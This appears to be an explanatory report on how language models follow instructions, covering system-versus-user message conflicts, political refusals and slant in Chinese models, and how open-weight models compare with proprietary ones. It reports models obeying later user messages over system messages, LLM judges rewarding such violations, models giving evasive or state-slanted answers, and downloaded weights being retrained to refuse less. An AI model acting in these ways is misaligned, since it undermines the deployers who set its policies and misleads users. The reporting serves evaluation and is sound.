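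A model that refused every request would pass many of these tests, since a refusal usually satisfies a prohibition. McCauley and colleagues therefore included 299 tests with requests compatible with the system message, and the models passed 97% of these tests on average.

### What decides which instruction wins?

A system message usually comes first, has its own role in the chat template and reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these features by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing how it reached the model. In one task, messages gave conflicting instructions for writing the same field name, so the model could obey only one. Programs scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

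Qwen models mostly ignored the system message when a later message contradicted it. Among replies that obeyed one of the two messages, Qwen3 14B followed the system message 6% of the time with thinking mode off and 17% with it on. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to prioritize system messages, usually followed the system message when they took an action.

On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model was less likely to follow a policy in the system message than the same text, labeled, at the start of a user message. The instruction hierarchy requires the opposite, since it ranks system messages above user messages. At most 2.9% of replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged.

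The judges used in training may be part of the problem. Wen and colleagues found that LLM judges often prefer an answer that follows the user's request but violates the system message. On examples from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such a judge to choose answers for DPO would train the model to put the user's request above the system message.

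A model may internally represent a conflict between the system message and the user even when it obeys the wrong one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user, but its internal activity indicates which one it will follow. Adjusting that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, in a test of only four conflicts.

The right priority also depends on who is using the model. Putting the system message above the user's message makes sense when a company writes the system message and the public can't change it. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home writes both messages, so a conflict between them is more likely to be an oversight, and pointing it out may be more helpful than silently obeying the system message.

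### Political refusals

Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' refusals reflect these concerns by giving ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requested activity was the same in each setting.

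The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in the censorship of Chinese social media, which targets collective action more than criticism, but the models also refused some plain criticism. The experiments can't show whether regulation, training data or a developer's own choices caused these patterns. Comparisons of overall political refusal rates between Chinese and American models were less informative because the result depended on which models the researchers included.

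A refusal rate misses answers that are slanted or evasive. Liu and colleagues found that models more often deflected questions in Chinese instead of openly refusing. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured slant in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by checking how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English test alone would have made the model look much less slanted. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but a model could also score high by repeating text from its training data.

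Models from outside China were also trained on some Chinese state-coordinated media. Fortune described a 2026 study in Nature which found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A model can therefore pick up slant from its training text without its developer intending it.

An open-weight model's restrictions can be in its weights or in software that filters the developer's own service, and only those in the weights remain when someone downloads the model. According to the think tank CEIAS, the study R1dacted ran DeepSeek-R1 locally and found that the censorship was in the model itself.

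Reports differ on how easily other developers can remove the political slant of Chinese models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the slant. Both can be true, because a new model may answer a question the original avoided and still repeat the original's framing on less obvious subjects. Developers adapting one of these models should therefore check its answers on political subjects, in each language its users speak, as well as how often it refuses.

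## How do open models compare with proprietary ones?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones in general ability, but the gap in following requests is much smaller.

### How to compute a lag

An open model's lag is how much earlier a proprietary model first scored at least as high. Raschka (2026) measured this lag for the major open-weight releases since May 2024 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time, because the tests in the company's better-known index change between versions.

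Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Moonshot published K3.1's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before December 3. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

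A lag in days doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, 31 points above K3.1. Proprietary models had taken 84 days over the summer to climb about 14 points, from Ergo's level to K3.1's, and then climbed another 31 in about the same time. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag in days stays steady. yaroslavvb (2026) gives a similar warning in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using figures from June. GLM-5.2 had matched a proprietary model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

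Raschka counts only models that the public could use. A company may have kept an equally good model private for months, so the lag between developers could be longer than the lag between their products.

### Why the estimates differ

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's estimates of how open models compare with proprietary ones on several skills. Mozilla has an estimate based on task length, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one for cybersecurity.

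| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | 7 |

The general estimates of how far open models lag behind proprietary ones are close, and timing can explain much of the difference. Epoch's estimate of four months is an average since January, while Raschka's estimate of three months is for one model on one day, a month after that model's release.

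Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR, which estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For proprietary models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so a forecast from either trend is unreliable.

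The choice of test matters even within one skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. Epoch's cybersecurity index puts the same model six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest proprietary American models.

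### The gap in following requests

On LIFT-Bench, where models write documents under many constraints, open-weight models had the two highest average scores. Goldstein and colleagues report 0.90 for Kimi K3 and 0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was the best proprietary model, with 0.84, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.76.

The size of K3's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on how the averages are calculated. They give equal weight to two groups of tasks, those with rules for single sections and those with rules for the whole answer, although only 180 of the 784 tasks are in the second group. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the section tasks, so if every task counted equally, K3's overall lead would shrink from 0.06 to about 0.02.

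Scores on the whole-answer tasks also have little to do with general ability. GPT-5 nano tied with GPT-5.5 on them. GLM-5.3 scored 0.60, while the older GLM-5.2 scored 0.78, even though the two share a base model and differ only in post-training. Post-training can evidently improve or worsen this skill even when the base model stays the same. That may be why open developers can compete here, since they can improve post-training without matching the largest companies' spending on pretraining.

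Results are more mixed on ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues' test of constraints set during a conversation. On the tasks that programs check, the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B passed 28.8%, compared with 26.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so this is a tie.

The tie probably understates the open model, because the Claude models ran with thinking mode on and Qwen3.6 ran with it off. A smaller bias worked against the proprietary models, because their empty answers counted as failures. They returned empty answers about 4% of the time, in some cases because their providers' filters had blocked the prompt. Correcting for this would add only about a point to a typical proprietary score, and a user would also see an empty answer as a failure.

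Proprietary models did better on ComplexIF's rubric tasks, which cover things like tone and persona. All five of them finished ahead of all nine open-weight models:

| Model | Program-checked tasks | Rubric tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |
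| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |

A Claude model wrote the rubric tasks, but that can't explain why the two Gemini models also beat every open one. Thinking mode might explain some of the gap, since nearly all the open models again ran without it. Size is another likely reason, since the largest open model tested has 120 billion parameters and the comparison didn't include Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

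Together, the two tests suggest that the largest open models follow exact rules about as well as proprietary ones. Proprietary models may still be modestly better at following less exact instructions, although nobody has tested the largest open models on ComplexIF's rubrics.

The gaps are much wider in some other skills. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. This weakness could also cause a model to miss an instruction buried in a long document. On professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. However, K3 ranked first for building web pages and was within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. Most of these scores come from the models' developers.

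### How to read a release table

When developers release a model, they choose the rivals, sizes and settings for the comparison. The report on Apertus 1.5 is a good example because its authors make a strong claim about following instructions and publish the numbers behind it. Xu and colleagues, the Apertus developers, write that the smaller model beats every model they compared it with. These are some of the scores for models of similar size, all with thinking mode off:

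| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Olmo 3 7B | EuroLLM 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.1 | 82.8 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Multi-IF | 83.7 | 70.5 | 56.4 | 66.5 | 80.0 |
| IFBench | 35.3 | 28.3 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 47.2 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 36.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48.8 | 52.7 | 38.5 | 48.4 | 76.0 |
| MATH | 41.2 | 59.4 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 71.4 |

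The claim is true of the first three rows, which measure what the developers call instruction following. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares whole answers, Apertus ranked fourth of the seven models in the full table.

The full table has no proprietary models and only two open-weight ones, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 9B. Only Qwen is recent, as Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Apertus leads Qwen by one point on IFBench, or three prompts out of 300. On IFEval it leads by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points if the scores are treated as independent. Apertus was also trained on some of the types of constraint that IFEval tests.

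All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ComplexIF team also tested Gemma 4 12B on IFBench, where it scored 37.0, so Apertus might have lost its narrow lead on that test if the comparison had included slightly larger models.

Turning thinking off for every model treats them alike, but it may disadvantage a model that gains a lot from thinking, as Qwen3.5 9B did on ComplexIF. The Apertus developers have a second table with thinking on, but it compares Apertus with Olmo and K2 Think models, so it doesn't show whether Apertus would still beat Qwen.

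The Apertus developers seem to have run rival models properly. The ComplexIF team got 34.7 for Qwen3.5 9B on IFBench with thinking off, almost the same as the 34.3 in the Apertus table. Their scores for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B were also within about a point of those in the table.

The smaller Apertus model clearly leads fully open models of its size, but is roughly level with Qwen3.5 9B when neither generates reasoning before answering. The developers say their 70-billion-parameter model trails the strongest open-weight models on most measures. It scored 25.7 on IFBench, below the smaller Apertus model and well below Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 45.3.

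A report's text can also describe results more favorably than its tables do. The Apertus developers write that a 13-point gap with Qwen on English knowledge shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests. The 13-point figure matches the gap on one test, MMLU, while two or three points is about the median gap on the twelve multilingual and cultural tests. The average gap on those twelve is about 6 points, because Qwen leads by 14 points or more on three of them.

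### Fully open and open-weight models

The same tables show how much a user might give up by insisting on a fully open model. Here are the best scores in each group, which often come from different models:

| Test | Fully open, 7–9B | Open-weight, 8–9B | Fully open, 22–70B | Open-weight, 27–70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.1 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| IFBench | 35.3 | 34.3 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 64.9 | 71.8 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
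| MMLU-Pro | 52.7 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 81.6 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |

Among the small models, the fully open ones follow exact constraints as well as the open-weight ones but score much lower on knowledge tests. Among the larger models, the fully open ones score lower on every test in the table. The gap is probably wider among the largest models, since none of these fully open models has more than 70 billion parameters and the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

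Some of the difference comes from choices about data. The Apertus developers use only openly available data, leave out material with restrictive licences and respect websites' requests not to be crawled, even for pages collected before the request. These rules may leave the model with less knowledge. They matter less for learning to follow constraints, because developers can generate training examples for this skill and check them with programs.

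### Reasons to choose either kind

In September, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index at 60% of the price, and two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

The price per token can be misleading, because some models use many more tokens than others. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token request with a 500-token answer costs half a cent. If thinking increases the output to 6,000 tokens, it costs almost three cents. A model that charges 30% as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs 20% more for its output.

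Many tasks don't need the best model. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), the software founder Dhruv Amin compares using the best model for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Customers of the service can switch models easily, so open-weight models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

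A company that runs an open model itself can keep its data in-house, stay on one version for years, and inspect or retrain the model. These are the strongest reasons to choose an open model when a process has to behave the same way every time. But a company that uses an open model through a hosting service still sends its data to the host and depends on the host to keep that version available.

Mozilla's survey of developers, conducted with SlashData, found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones. About 27% of respondents named computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said performance wasn't good enough. Another challenge, named by 26%, was security, privacy or compliance, even though privacy is a reason to choose open models. A company that hosts its own model has to secure it and prove that it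 complies with the rules, while proprietary services often include security certifications and agreements not to keep customers' data.

The developer of a proprietary model can filter requests, block abusive users and correct mistakes later. Nobody can take back downloaded weights or stop users from retraining them to refuse less. AISI therefore calls the release of dangerously capable open models a persistent and irreversible risk, and treats the period before open models catch up with proprietary ones in cybersecurity as time for defenders to prepare. A business that deploys an open model for the public may need to add its own filters, and should include their cost when it compares prices.

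In the Mozilla survey, half of the developers used both open and proprietary models, 29% used only open ones, and 21% used only proprietary ones. One way to combine them is to send routine requests to a cheap open model and the hardest ones to a proprietary model.

### Chinese and American developers

Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models, but American ones became much more competitive in the last three months of 2026. In mid-October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection released its first model, Beam. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one, excluding those two. He estimated that the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half. Muse Spark Open was better than GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

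Moonshot then extended the Chinese lead with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon responded with Ergo on December 1. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is now the best American open-weight model and is about three months behind K3.1. He measures general ability, so his results are only weak evidence of which model follows requests better.

Chinese models are also widely used. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on the routing service OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. According to figures from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, Chinese developers released the largest open-weight models in nearly every month from January to August, and Qwen was the most common starting point for other people's models (summarised in news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026).

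The largest models account for few downloads. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads to date, and no model from 2026 was in the top 25. Rankings by downloads therefore differ from rankings by tokens. A small model may be downloaded millions of times for simple jobs, while most people use a model as large as K3 through a service.

Better American models could take some of this market quickly. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. He thinks the licence is the main thing that could limit Muse Spark Open's adoption. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them.

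American and Chinese developers are becoming more careful about how they release capable models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would run without the filters on Meta's own service, and the company still recommends that deployers add their own filters. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, Axios reported, before releasing it more widely.
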